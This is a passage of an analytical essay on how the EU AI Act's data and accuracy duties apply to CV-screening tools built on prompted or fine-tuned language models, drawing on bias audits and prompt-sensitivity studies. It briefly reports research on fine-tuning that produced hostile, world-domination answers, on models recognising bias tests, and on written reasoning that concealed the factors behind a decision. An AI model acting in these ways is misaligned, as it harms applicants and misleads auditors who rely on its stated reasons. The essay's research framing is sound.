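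The grammar of Article 10(6) doesn't settle this. "Not using" follows "systems" and most naturally describes them, which slightly favours looking at the system as a whole. But developers use training techniques to build a system, and the finished system doesn't use them. Version A does no training while it ranks applicants, yet everyone agrees that Article 10(1) covers it.

The fifth premise can also be challenged. Training data are defined as data used to train an AI system, but the maker trained a model, which is not a system on its own. The reply is that the model's parameters are now part of the vendor's system, and the maker's data were used to fit them.

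### If the duties reach the original training data

*AI Act for the Working Programmer* gives the example of AutoRa, a university admissions tool that uses a general-purpose model to compare applicants in pairs and combines the results into a partial ranking. The paper argues that Article 10 requires data to be judged against the system's intended purpose, which using a general-purpose model does not change. AutoRa's provider would therefore have to examine the model's original training data for bias. The provider is unlikely to be able to do this, according to the paper, because the model's makers can protect their trade secrets and will probably disclose as little as possible. The paper acknowledges this major obstacle but argues that limiting providers' responsibility to the parts they built would not have protected people well enough.

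This is how product law usually treats components. A car maker, for example, is responsible for faulty brakes even if it bought them from a supplier. AutoRa is a poor test of the dispute, though, because its provider also fine-tuned the model on five years of admissions decisions. Fine-tuning is a training technique, so the provider could not have relied on Article 10(6) anyway.

The Hacker study appears to support the same result. It states that once someone deploys a general-purpose model in a high-risk setting, Article 10 applies through Article 25(1)(c), the rule on repurposing. The statement comes in a discussion of how firms compile training data for such models, which suggests that it refers to those data. But Article 25(1)(c) only determines who becomes the provider. The new provider takes on all of Article 10, including paragraph 6, so Article 25 does not settle which data the duties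 cover. Article 25(1)(c) is also unnecessary for Version B, because its vendor is already a provider.

The European Commission's online summary of Article 10 says the requirements apply to all data sets used in high-risk systems, "even those not involving model training". Taken literally, that contradicts Article 10(6). It may mean only that the requirements still cover testing data when nobody trains a model. The Commission notes that its summaries are not legally binding.

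*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a narrower case about the origin and original purpose of personal data. According to an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates EU privacy regulators, deployers may have to assess whether a model maker lawfully used personal data that the model retains. To do so, they need information from the system's provider, which can only get it from the maker. The paper concludes that the duty to record the origin of data can be read as covering the model's training data. This is a good reason to pass on information about the data's origin, but it does not show that the vendor must also prove the data representative.

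Applying the full duties to Version B would come close to banning it. The vendor would have to show that a body of text it has never seen is relevant to ranking job applicants and sufficiently representative of them. Even with full access, it is unclear what relevance and representativeness would mean for a collection of recipes, court judgments and forum posts, most of which have nothing to do with hiring but may still help the model to read a CV. The legislators do not seem to have wanted such a ban, because Article 25(4), as amended, expressly deals with general-purpose models as components of high-risk systems. They evidently expected providers to build on these models.

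### If only the test set counts

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which presents a compliance toolkit they designed with a bank. They assume a system much like Version B, which uses another firm's model to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist, without training or fine-tuning it. The toolkit has 94 checklist items and 488 questions, filtered to fit that system. Its items under Article 10(2) refer only to testing data, which is the result under Article 10(6) if what matters is how the provider developed the system.

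The vendor still has a good deal of work to do. The toolkit includes questions about how the vendor chose the target labels, who annotated the test cases and with what expertise, which parts of a CV it assumes will predict performance at work, and whether the sample is large enough once split by group. If 80 of 4,000 test applications came from people with a declared disability, a measured error rate of 12% for that group would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. Another question is whether the vendor assessed the data available for training its own system, so the vendor should also document its decision to train nothing. Under Article 9, it has to analyse possible bias in the maker's model as a risk.

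The objection to this approach is that it requires the least accounting for data that nobody outside the model maker can inspect. Version A's vendor must account for 16,000 applications that it can read one by one, while Version B's vendor need not account for the far larger body of text used to train its model. A defender of the full duties can add that Article 10(6) has an obvious use elsewhere. It fits a system of hand-written rules that gives ten points for a degree and five for a language, because such a system has no training data.

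### If each firm answers for the data it controls

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, divide the work between a model's maker and the downstream firm that builds on it. They translate the Act into automatic checks that run before and after each release, and sort the data into three layers. For the original training data, the downstream firm only checks that the maker has published the summary Article 53 requires and that it is machine-readable. For fine-tuning data, the firm records each example's source, who annotated it and which quality filters were applied. For the document store, it tracks versions and logs what the system retrieved for each request.

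Paul and Nandy rely on Articles 25 and 53, which give the model's maker its own duties and provide for a written agreement on what it will share. This division of labour is sensible because each firm does only what it can do, but Article 10 less clearly supports it, since that article doesn't mention control. Article 26(4) limits the deployer's duty on input data to data under its control, so the absence of similar words in Article 10 looks deliberate. Paul and Nandy also go further than Article 10 by treating the document store as part of the system's effective training data. Retrieved documents fall outside the statutory definition of training data because they aren't used to fit the model's parameters.

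For Version B without a document store, the practical result is almost the same as under the testing-only approach, with an added check that the maker's summary exists. That check would show little about whether the model suits hiring.

For a system that its provider merely prompts, the testing-only approach probably fits the text best, though not by much. Article 10 binds the provider, but only the firm assembling a data set can carry out most of the practices it lists, such as labelling, cleaning and formulating assumptions. A real drawback of this approach is that nobody would have to check whether the model's original training data are suitable for ranking job applicants, because the model's maker has no such duty either.

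### A small amount of fine-tuning

If the vendor fine-tunes the model on 2,000 of the employer's old decisions, it has used a training technique and can no longer rely on Article 10(6). The 2,000 decisions are training data, and every duty that applied to Version A's applications applies to them. Whether the maker's data also count as training data now depends only on the fifth premise. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a narrow reading, which covers only the data the vendor used for fine-tuning, and a broad reading, which also includes the data the maker used to train the model.

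The vendor could not easily use the provision on combining data sets to show that its fine-tuning data and the original data together meet the standard. A well-chosen fine-tuning set might make up for gaps in the original data, but *AI Act for the Working Programmer* points out that it is hard to determine what a model retains or forgets after fine-tuning.

Under the broad reading, a vendor that trained the model on 2,000 carefully checked examples would also become responsible for the maker's entire data set, although it had no such responsibility while it only wrote prompts. This strange result counts in favour of the narrow reading, but that reading is odd too. It requires fifty CVs that a recruiter has ranked to meet the standard in Article 10 if the vendor fine-tunes the model on them, but not if it pastes them into the prompt.

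## Bias and representativeness without access to the training data

The duties on training data are meant to keep a hiring tool from putting applicants at a disadvantage because of their sex, origin, age or disability. For a classifier, examining the data is a good way to do this. The vendor of Version B can't examine the model's original training data, but it can examine the material it adds to the model and test how the finished tool treats different applicants.

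### Why representative data protect applicants from a classifier

The average error that training minimises gives each group of applicants a weight equal to its share of the data:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{g} p_g \, L_g(\theta)$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of examples from group $g$, and $L_g$ is the average error within that group. Suppose only 3% of the 16,000 applications used to train Version A came from people over 55. Doubling that group's error would barely change the total, so training may settle on parameters that fit younger applicants well and older ones badly. Adding more applications from older people would raise their weight in the total. The vendor also knows to look for the problem in these examples, since a classifier learns about applicants only from them.

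Representative data does not guarantee fair results, since a faithful sample of an employer's decisions also contains the employer's prejudices. But examining the data for bias is informative for Version A, because if the recruiters favoured men over equally qualified women, the classifier will probably do the same.

The inference is much weaker for Version B. Nobody can say which parts of the original training text affect how the model ranks applicants. The maker's later training can suppress or reverse a tendency that came from that text, and the prompt can change the model's behaviour again.

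Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, provide some evidence that the later training matters. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates, identical except for a name typical of Black or White Americans, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. The newer models presumably learned from much the same kind of text, so Gao and colleagues suspect that later training caused the reversal, though they could not observe that training. Anyone who had searched the original data for old prejudices would probably have predicted the wrong direction of bias for most of these models.

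The prompt also affects bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real CVs with altered names. With a plain prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture raised one model's gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, even though the instruction was still there. Gaps reached 12 points across the models and settings tested, and they consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Version B's vendor would normally send this kind of context with each vacancy, so the tool might treat applicants equally for one customer but not for another.

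### Worked examples in the prompt

The vendor chooses which worked examples to include, their order, and the outcomes they show. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared the first two choices by testing ten sets of examples in ten different orders. Accuracy varied by about 2.3 percentage points (one standard deviation) when they changed the examples and by 2.0 points when they changed only the order. An order that worked best on one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another. These results concern accuracy rather than bias, and most of the models were small, but they suggest that an order chosen using warehouse vacancies may not suit a law firm.

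The balance of outcomes among the worked examples can have a much larger effect. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used a small model to judge whether answers to questions about videos were acceptable. When three of the four examples were acceptances, the model accepted 86% of the answers in one data set, while human judges accepted 56.5%. When three of the four were rejections, the model accepted 58%. Only one set of examples leaned towards acceptance, and it also had a different mix of questions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

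The asymmetry may not be general, either. In *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025), a model that imitated survey respondents chose one answer 80% of the time when given randomly selected examples, 82% when every example showed that answer, and 58% when none did. In that experiment, leaving the answer out had a larger effect than showing it in every example.

For discrimination, it matters more whether outcomes in the examples differ between groups. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested this with medical images, keeping the number of examples constant and varying how often each group's examples showed disease. The models' predictions for patients with light and dark skin then diverged by up to 30 percentage points, and those for men and women in chest X-rays by about 10. The researchers suggest that the gap was smaller for sex because the models identified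 it less reliably than skin type. Names and pronouns make an applicant's sex easy to identify in a CV, so examples in a hiring prompt may carry a similar risk.

Balancing the examples doesn't always help. Without examples, GPT-4o predicted skin cancer at similar rates for patients with dark and light skin. When Xu and colleagues added examples with equal cancer rates for both groups, it predicted cancer about 10 percentage points more often for patients with dark skin. The models tested are now old, but the result is a good reason to test a prompt rather than rely on the composition of its examples. The three example CVs could not represent every relevant group anyway. The vendor can compare the rankings with and without them, and drop them if they create a gap between groups that accuracy doesn't justify.

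### Documents in the store

An employer's document store can bias a recruitment tool if the documents are incomplete, outdated or skewed. If the hiring guidelines describe office jobs in detail but hardly mention warehouse jobs, a search for a warehouse vacancy may return office criteria, and the tool may mark applicants down for weak presentation skills. An old guideline that treats career breaks as a warning sign may count against parents returning to work until someone deletes it. Profiles of successful past employees may all describe men.

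The effect of such a skew depends on which documents the search returns and where they appear in the prompt. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes experiments that varied the mix of groups at each position in the retrieved text, with four open models and with political and gender bias as test cases. The researchers approximated the bias of the output by a weighted sum:

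$$B_{\text{output}} \approx \sum_k w_k\, b_k$$

In this simplified form, $b_k$ is the skew of the documents at position $k$, and $w_k$ is the model's sensitivity to that position. The approximation predicted bias in new configurations in 17 of 24 settings. It failed in the other seven, so it is not a general law, and none of the settings involved hiring. Even so, a store with equal numbers of male and female profiles could produce skewed rankings if the search usually puts the male profiles in the positions to which the model is most sensitive.

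The vendor therefore has to examine both the whole store and what the search returns for real vacancies. A measure used in *Towards FairRAG* (2026) could help. It compares the share of one sex among the retrieved biographies with its share among the sources the model cites. If half of the retrieved profiles describe women but only a quarter of the cited ones do, the model is adding to the bias, and changing the store may not be enough.

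### Fine-tuning sets

Fine-tuning data seem easier to judge because the vendor holds them, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the subject of the data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

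A second version of the data contained the same flawed code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a computer security class. Fine-tuning on that version had almost no such effect. An inspector who judged the code only by its relevance to programming would have seen no difference between the two versions.

The experiment shows that fine-tuning a model on data for one task can also change its behavior on other tasks. It does not show that fine-tuning on ordinary hiring decisions would make a model hostile, since they are much less strange than secretly flawed code. But if the vendor fine-tunes Version B on 2,000 decisions about sales jobs, the model might also change how it ranks nurses or what it writes about rejected candidates. The vendor would need to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, including on jobs and groups that the 2,000 decisions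 do not cover.

### Audits of CV screening

Audits test a model's behaviour directly, so they don't require its training data. Hiring audits have produced different results about which groups models favour. Gao and colleagues found that most of the newer models invited women more often than men, by up to 5.8 points. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in the other direction in salary estimates. The study used 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models assessed every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

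Part of the explanation is that Keita and colleagues changed other wording as well as names, so the same person might be a "technical lead" in the male version and a "people manager" in the female one. In a separate test on 300 CVs with four of the models, this wording affected the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four of the eight, where they explained roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. The question put to the model may also matter, since a model could invite women to interview more often and still expect them to earn less.

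Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no evidence of racial bias in five models current in 2026. They varied the names on 12 profiles in each of three areas (hiring, lending and medical triage) and asked for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In an extended test of hiring, they could rule out an average ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 places, compared with an advantage of 0.11 places for being listed first. This is fairly reassuring about the newest models, but the prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only when they added realistic details. It is unclear whether the newest models would do as well with those details.

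An average can also hide unfairness to individuals. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs under different names. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the sentence assessing the candidate sometimes did, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. When another model made hiring judgements from the summaries, the name could change the result, though no group consistently gained or lost. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), one model gave the same surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with names associated with Hispanic men and 85 with names associated with South Asian women.

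These audits hold qualifications constant, so they cannot show how a tool treats groups whose real CVs differ. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) instead uses about 10,000 real applications, with names and other personal details removed. It compares a model trained for hiring with nine prompted general-purpose models, much like Versions A and B. For each racial group, it calculates the share of candidates who scored at or above the median, then divides the lowest share by the highest. New York City's bias audit law also uses this ratio. The trained model's ratio was 0.957, while the general-purpose models' ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809.

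The researchers work for the company that sells the trained model and used its own data, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. Some of the difference may also reflect relevant experience. But a gap that appears even without names still matters, because EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a group without adequate justification. A vendor therefore needs to compare real applicants as well as run a test that changes names.

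### A matched-pair test for Version B

The vendor can't find bias just by reading Version B's stated reasons. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which a model's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

A matched-pair test compares the decisions themselves. Suppose the vendor takes 2,000 realistic CVs and makes two copies of each, one with a man's name and pronouns and one with a woman's. It places each copy in a batch with the same 19 other CVs, in the same position, and records whether the tool ranks it in the top five. The two copies should not share a batch, because when Vohra and Ravikiran gave models identical candidates side by side, the models always ranked them equally and usually identified the request as a test of bias.

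The vendor might get these invented results:

| | Woman's copy in top five | Woman's copy not in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Man's copy in top five | 420 | 98 |
| Man's copy not in top five | 62 | 1,420 |

The tool shortlists 518 of the men's copies (25.9%) and 482 of the women's (24.1%), a gap of 1.8 percentage points. Only the 160 pairs with different results reveal anything about the gap. If the name made no difference, they should divide about equally. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues also used, measures how far they depart from that:

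$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|98-62|-1)^2}{98+62} = \frac{35^2}{160} \approx 7.7$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the vendor has good evidence of a gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 to 3.0 points. With 500 pairs and a similar pattern, say 25 against 15, the value would be only 2.0, and the vendor would find no significant bias in the same tool.

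If the 160 pairs had split 80 to 80, the gap would be zero, but 160 candidates would still have had different results under different names. To find out whether the names caused this, the vendor should also run pairs of identical copies. If about 160 of those pairs differ, the cause is probably the model's randomness. If only 20 do, the names are changing individual results even though neither sex loses on average.

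### Correcting the output instead of the data

Hacker and colleagues propose that Article 10 should focus on results, mainly because adjusting a model's output can sometimes achieve fairness more efficiently and reliably than rebalancing its training data. Developers could choose how to reduce bias, provided they showed that their method worked. At a minimum, they would have a defence if they showed that they had effectively corrected a data imbalance at a later stage.

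The Omnibus did not adopt this proposal. The proposal would matter most for Version A and a fine-tuned Version B, because it would let their vendors keep an unbalanced data set if they corrected its effects. If only testing data count for the prompted version, the law already comes close to the proposal, since the vendor must look for bias in its test cases and act on what it finds.

The vendor of Version B could try several corrections. It could shuffle each batch and average several rankings, which would reduce the advantage of being listed first but cost more. It could also filter biased documents out of the retrieved text, as *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) suggests. Removing names is easy but incomplete, because Karvonen and Marks found that models also responded to membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. They had more success altering the model's internal calculations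 to neutralise signals of race and sex, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points even for the college networks. But this requires access to the model's internals, which a vendor using a closed model over the internet doesn't have.

Using different cut-offs for men and women would close the gap in the worked example, but it could be direct discrimination, so the method may be unlawful even if its results are fair on average.

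A more basic problem with judging outputs is that a test covers only the groups and uses its designers thought to include. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, three age bands and the presence or absence of a disability make 72 combinations. Adding ten occupations and three languages raises that to 2,160, and testing 2,000 pairs for each would require 4.3 million pairs. Even then, a new customer's company description could produce a gap the test missed.

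Inspecting data has the same weakness as testing outputs, because an inspector also counts only the groups that come to mind, and job applications often don't record religion or disability. Tests have one advantage, since the vendor can write 2,000 CVs that mention a disability even if very few real applicants do. A narrow intended purpose also reduces the number of combinations to test. For Version A, this defence of testing is only partly convincing, because an inspector who finds 12 applicants from some group has discovered a likely weakness before running any test. For Version B, the original data offer no comparably reliable warning, so output tests are the better safeguard, provided the vendor repeats them with each customer's real prompts and documents.

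### Using sensitive data to find bias

A matched-pair test can use fictitious people, but comparing real applicants by ethnic origin, religion or disability requires sensitive ("special category") personal data. Sex and age are not special categories, so vendors can compare applicants by either under the ordinary data protection rules. For special category data, vendors can rely on Article 4a, the wider permission that the Omnibus introduced. The amended Article 10(6) expressly links this permission to testing data, so vendors that do no training can also use it.

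The vendor may struggle to show that other data would be inadequate, since a test with fictitious names finds some kinds of bias without any sensitive data. Its best argument is that such a test can't find a disadvantage caused by differences between real CVs. The vendor must also use pseudonyms where possible, restrict and document access to the sensitive data, and record why it needed that data.

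Hacker and colleagues argued that the earlier provision lifted only the special ban on using sensitive data, so a firm still needed an ordinary legal ground, typically its legitimate interests. They wanted the Act to state this explicitly, but Article 4a does not.

The European Union's legislators extended the permission because deployers can also cause bias, and because bias can arise in other systems and in models. A model's maker can therefore use sensitive data to look for bias before any vendor builds on the model. An employer can use it to check whether its own document store or choice of criteria disadvantages an ethnic group. This is valuable for Version B, because the employer receives the real applications and may know more about the applicants than the vendor does. But Article 4a does not require the model's maker or the employer to run these checks.

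## Accuracy when the output is open-ended and depends on the prompt

Testing the output is the best available check on bias in Version B, and Article 15 makes such tests necessary for every high-risk system. The provider must design the system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its lifecycle, and must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, in the amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke, the instructions must also state the level of accuracy that deployers can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it.

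The Act sets no minimum accuracy figure. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, found no adopted standard, guideline or court decision that makes this more precise. The European standards bodies were still drafting the relevant standard in January 2026, and it will probably deal mostly with procedure. In its request for that standard, the Commission treats accuracy as a system's ability to do the task it was designed for. This is broader than the statistical measure of the same name, which is the share of predictions that are correct.

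A figure such as "88% accurate" presumes that:

1. the system chooses from a fixed set of answers
2. people agree on which answer is correct in each test case
3. the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use
4. the system behaves in use as it did in the test.

Version A, the trained classifier, meets these conditions fairly well. It predicts either an interview or no interview, the employer's records supply the answer, the test cases are real applications to the same employer, and the same application always gets the same score.

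### Choices that remain for a classifier

Even so, the vendor of Version A has to make four choices that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe as partly technical and partly moral. Their example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Because melanoma is rare, a program could be more than 99% accurate without ever reporting a case.

The choice of metric matters just as much in hiring. Suppose the employer invited 400 of the 4,000 applicants in Version A's test set. The classifier's 480 errors could be 40 good applicants missed and 440 weak ones recommended, or 200 good applicants missed and 280 weak ones recommended. Its accuracy is 88% in both cases, but its recall (the share of good applicants it finds) is 90% in the first and 50% in the second. A program that rejected everyone would have an accuracy of 90% and a recall of 0%.

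The vendor must then decide how to balance the metrics. It could combine recall with precision (the share of recommended applicants who are good) in a single score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a combined score hides the weight given to each kind of error, so separate figures are easier to check. For the third choice, how to measure, the vendor must decide which test cases to use, which groups to represent in them, and how to estimate the uncertainty. A test set may contain enough women and enough older applicants but very few older women.

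Finally, someone has to decide what result is good enough. Human recruiters are an obvious first benchmark, but the vendor must choose whether to compare the tool with the average recruiter or the best one. It must also consider the tool's role, since a tool that rejects applicants without anyone reading their CVs should arguably meet a higher standard than one that only suggests which to read first.

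### What is the correct ranking?

Version B, the prompted tool, faces all these choices as well as some doubt about what a correct answer would be. Twenty CVs can be put in about 2.4 quintillion orders, so the vendor can't simply count exact matches with a correct ranking. It needs a measure of closeness. A common one is Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of applicants and compares their order in two rankings:

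$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of applicants, $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. With 20 applicants there are 190 pairs, so if 19 of them are reversed, tau is (171 − 19)/190, or 0.8.

That figure can describe very different results for an employer that interviews five people. If the tool puts the worst applicant first and leaves everyone else in order, exactly 19 pairs are reversed, and the worst applicant gets an interview instead of the fifth-best. If the 19 reversed pairs all lie below fifth place, the five best applicants still get the interviews. The employer therefore needs a measure of the top five, such as how many of the five best applicants the tool places there.

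All these measures need a reference ranking. The employer's old records usually show who got an interview but don't rank the others. Experienced recruiters could rank test batches, but experts often disagree about such judgements. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated people's conflict resolution and project management from conversations. After several rounds of training to align their ratings, their agreement was only 0.45 to 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

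Such disagreement limits what any test can show. If 10% of the labels are wrong in a test with two possible answers, a perfect tool will score 90%. A tool that is right 90% of the time will score about 82%, provided its errors are unrelated to those in the labels.

Asking recruiters to confirm the tool's own output is quicker but doesn't establish accuracy. *Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (2026) reports that labels from GPT-5.2 mini matched recruiters' recorded decisions in 924 of 927 cases. But the recruiters had seen the deployed system's prediction before deciding, and they gave feedback only on selected candidates, so the paper rightly calls the result agreement, not accuracy. Having other models judge the output doesn't establish accuracy either. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models reached different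 final judgements on 39% of CVs.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built pairs of CVs for which the right choice was known. They started with a CV that met a job's requirements, then removed some required qualifications or added some preferred ones. Recruiters may disagree about other things, but they should prefer the CV with strictly more relevant qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the better CV in 96% of pairs. Models did worse when the two CVs were more alike, and they often chose between equally qualified candidates even though they could have declined to.

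Version B's vendor could use such pairs as a minimum test, and a tool that failed it would clearly be inadequate. Passing would be less conclusive, because real applicants seldom differ so neatly. One may have more experience while the other speaks better German, and which matters more depends on the employer.

The form of the output also affects accuracy. *Can AI Judge You?* compared six forms, including yes-or-no decisions, scores out of 100 and rankings, using four models current in late 2026. Of the six, scores responded most reliably to added or removed qualifications. For a software engineering job, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after the researchers removed three required qualifications, but the model still shortlisted the candidate every time when asked for a yes or no. In comparisons of two CVs, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second,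 and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. Version B ranks CVs in batches, so its vendor chose a form of output that is sensitive to order.

### When the ranking is right and the reason is false

Version B's written reasons can also be wrong. For example, it could correctly rank an applicant third but give the reason that she has no database experience, when her CV describes four years of it. Kendall's tau would not detect this error because it compares only the rankings.

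Whether the false reason counts under Article 15 depends on the tool's task. On the Commission's broad reading of accuracy, a vendor that sells ranked lists with reasons has designed the tool to produce both, so a false reason is a failure at part of the task. A defence that the reasons are only illustrative and the ranking is the product would be weak, because recruiters will naturally use the reasons to decide whether to override the ranking. A recruiter who believes the sentence about databases may reject a good candidate whom the tool ranked correctly.

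The vendor can measure this by splitting each reason into separate factual statements and checking them against the CV. If 500 reasons contain 1,500 statements and 60 are false, the error rate per statement is 4%. But if each false statement concerns a different person, 12% of applicants have something false written about them, and that is probably the more useful figure to declare.

Errors of this kind can be common even in recent models. In one part of *Can AI Judge You?*, four models had to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably detected preferred qualifications that the researchers had added. When three required ones were missing, detection ranged from 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 26% for MiniMax-M3. Comparing a model's statements with the CV would catch a claim that a missing qualification is present.

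### Sensitivity to wording and format

A test score for Version B measures its accuracy with a particular prompt, and small edits to that prompt can alter the result. The largest effects come from older studies. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2024 study in which formatting changes that kept the meaning, such as different spacing or capital letters, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separated worked examples could still shift accuracy by 30 points.

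Some of this came from how researchers marked the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts each. With a rigid marking method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt. When another model judged whether the answers had the right meaning, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to half a point. They concluded that newer models are much less sensitive to prompts than people had thought.

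This favours Version B, with two reservations. First, the vendor's software has to extract the ranking from the model's text. If a change of wording makes the model return a list that the software can't read, the product fails even if the list is sensible. Second, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. When people checked a sample of the answers, 27% of questions had correct answers under some prompts and wrong answers under others.

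The prompt affects some models much more than others. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to decide whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard prompt, it answered "yes" in 304 of 308 cases and was right only about 54% of the time. Its accuracy recovered with a simpler prompt, and two Claude models exceeded 87% with the standard one. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gave commercial models an eye-chart task with two versions of the prompt. Claude gave the same answers under both versions on every chart, while Gemini in its slower reasoning mode did so on only half the charts. A vendor can't tell from a model's general reputation how much the prompt will affect its own tool.

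Applicants also choose their own wording. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote CVs for 102 fictitious candidates, then changed the length, structure, polish or layout without changing the qualifications. The models scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores of pairs of candidates. Changing the presentation changed the result of 29% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model. The best model put the stronger candidate ahead in 78% of pairs, but 30% of its results still changed. These were small models, mostly from 2024, so the rates for Version B would probably be lower. Even so, the study shows why the vendor should measure stability separately from accuracy, since a changed result can correct an earlier mistake and a stable tool can repeat the same mistake.

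In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded benchmark problems in about 20 ways each, keeping the answers the same. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, solved 93.4% of one set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but the share it solved in every wording tested was only 38.2%. This means that many correct answers depended on the wording, but not that an unlucky wording would reduce Phi-4's accuracy to 38%. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each version of a problem would solve all 20 versions only 36% of the time.

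### Variation between identical runs

Version B may also rank the same batch differently from one run to the next, and setting the temperature to zero does not reliably prevent this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated the same tests ten times and got different scores even at temperature zero. *M-GATE* (2026) notes that certain reasoning models don't offer the setting.

Variation between runs often has little effect on average accuracy. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 scored close to 96% on a programming task in each of three runs. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the same program at temperature zero, and all of them were correct.

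When two runs rank applicants differently, the difference may decide who gets an interview. Suppose two runs of Version B each decide correctly whether to shortlist 450 of 500 applicants. Both are 90% accurate, but if they make different mistakes, they could disagree about as many as 100 applicants. Article 15(1) requires consistent accuracy, and the vendor could argue that two runs with the same average satisfy it. Article 15(4) is harder to satisfy because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". Averaging several rankings would reduce both this variation and the effect of order. Rewriting the prompt might not reduce the variation, since *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that better prompts improved average quality but didn't make runs more consistent.

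### Test cases the model has already seen

A test measures ability only if the system hasn't already learned the answers. Version A's vendor kept its 4,000 test applications out of training, but Version B's vendor can't check what the model was trained on. If that vendor tests with a public collection of CVs and hiring labels, the training data may have included both, as Castleman and colleagues warn.

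In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two small models scored 6 to 10 points lower on public science test questions after the researchers reworded them. The models may have memorized the original wording, or they may just be sensitive to wording in general, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Version B is safer with cases that have never been public. An employer's old applications are suitable if the employer may lawfully use them this way. New CVs written for current vacancies are also suitable, and Castleman and colleagues built their test this way. The vendor has to send these cases to the model maker to run the test, so the contract should prohibit the maker from training on them.

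### How many cases, and how many prompts

Suppose the vendor takes one pair of applicants from each of 500 vacancies, and a panel of recruiters agrees on the stronger applicant in each pair. Version B ranks that person higher in 450 cases, or 90%. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.026$$

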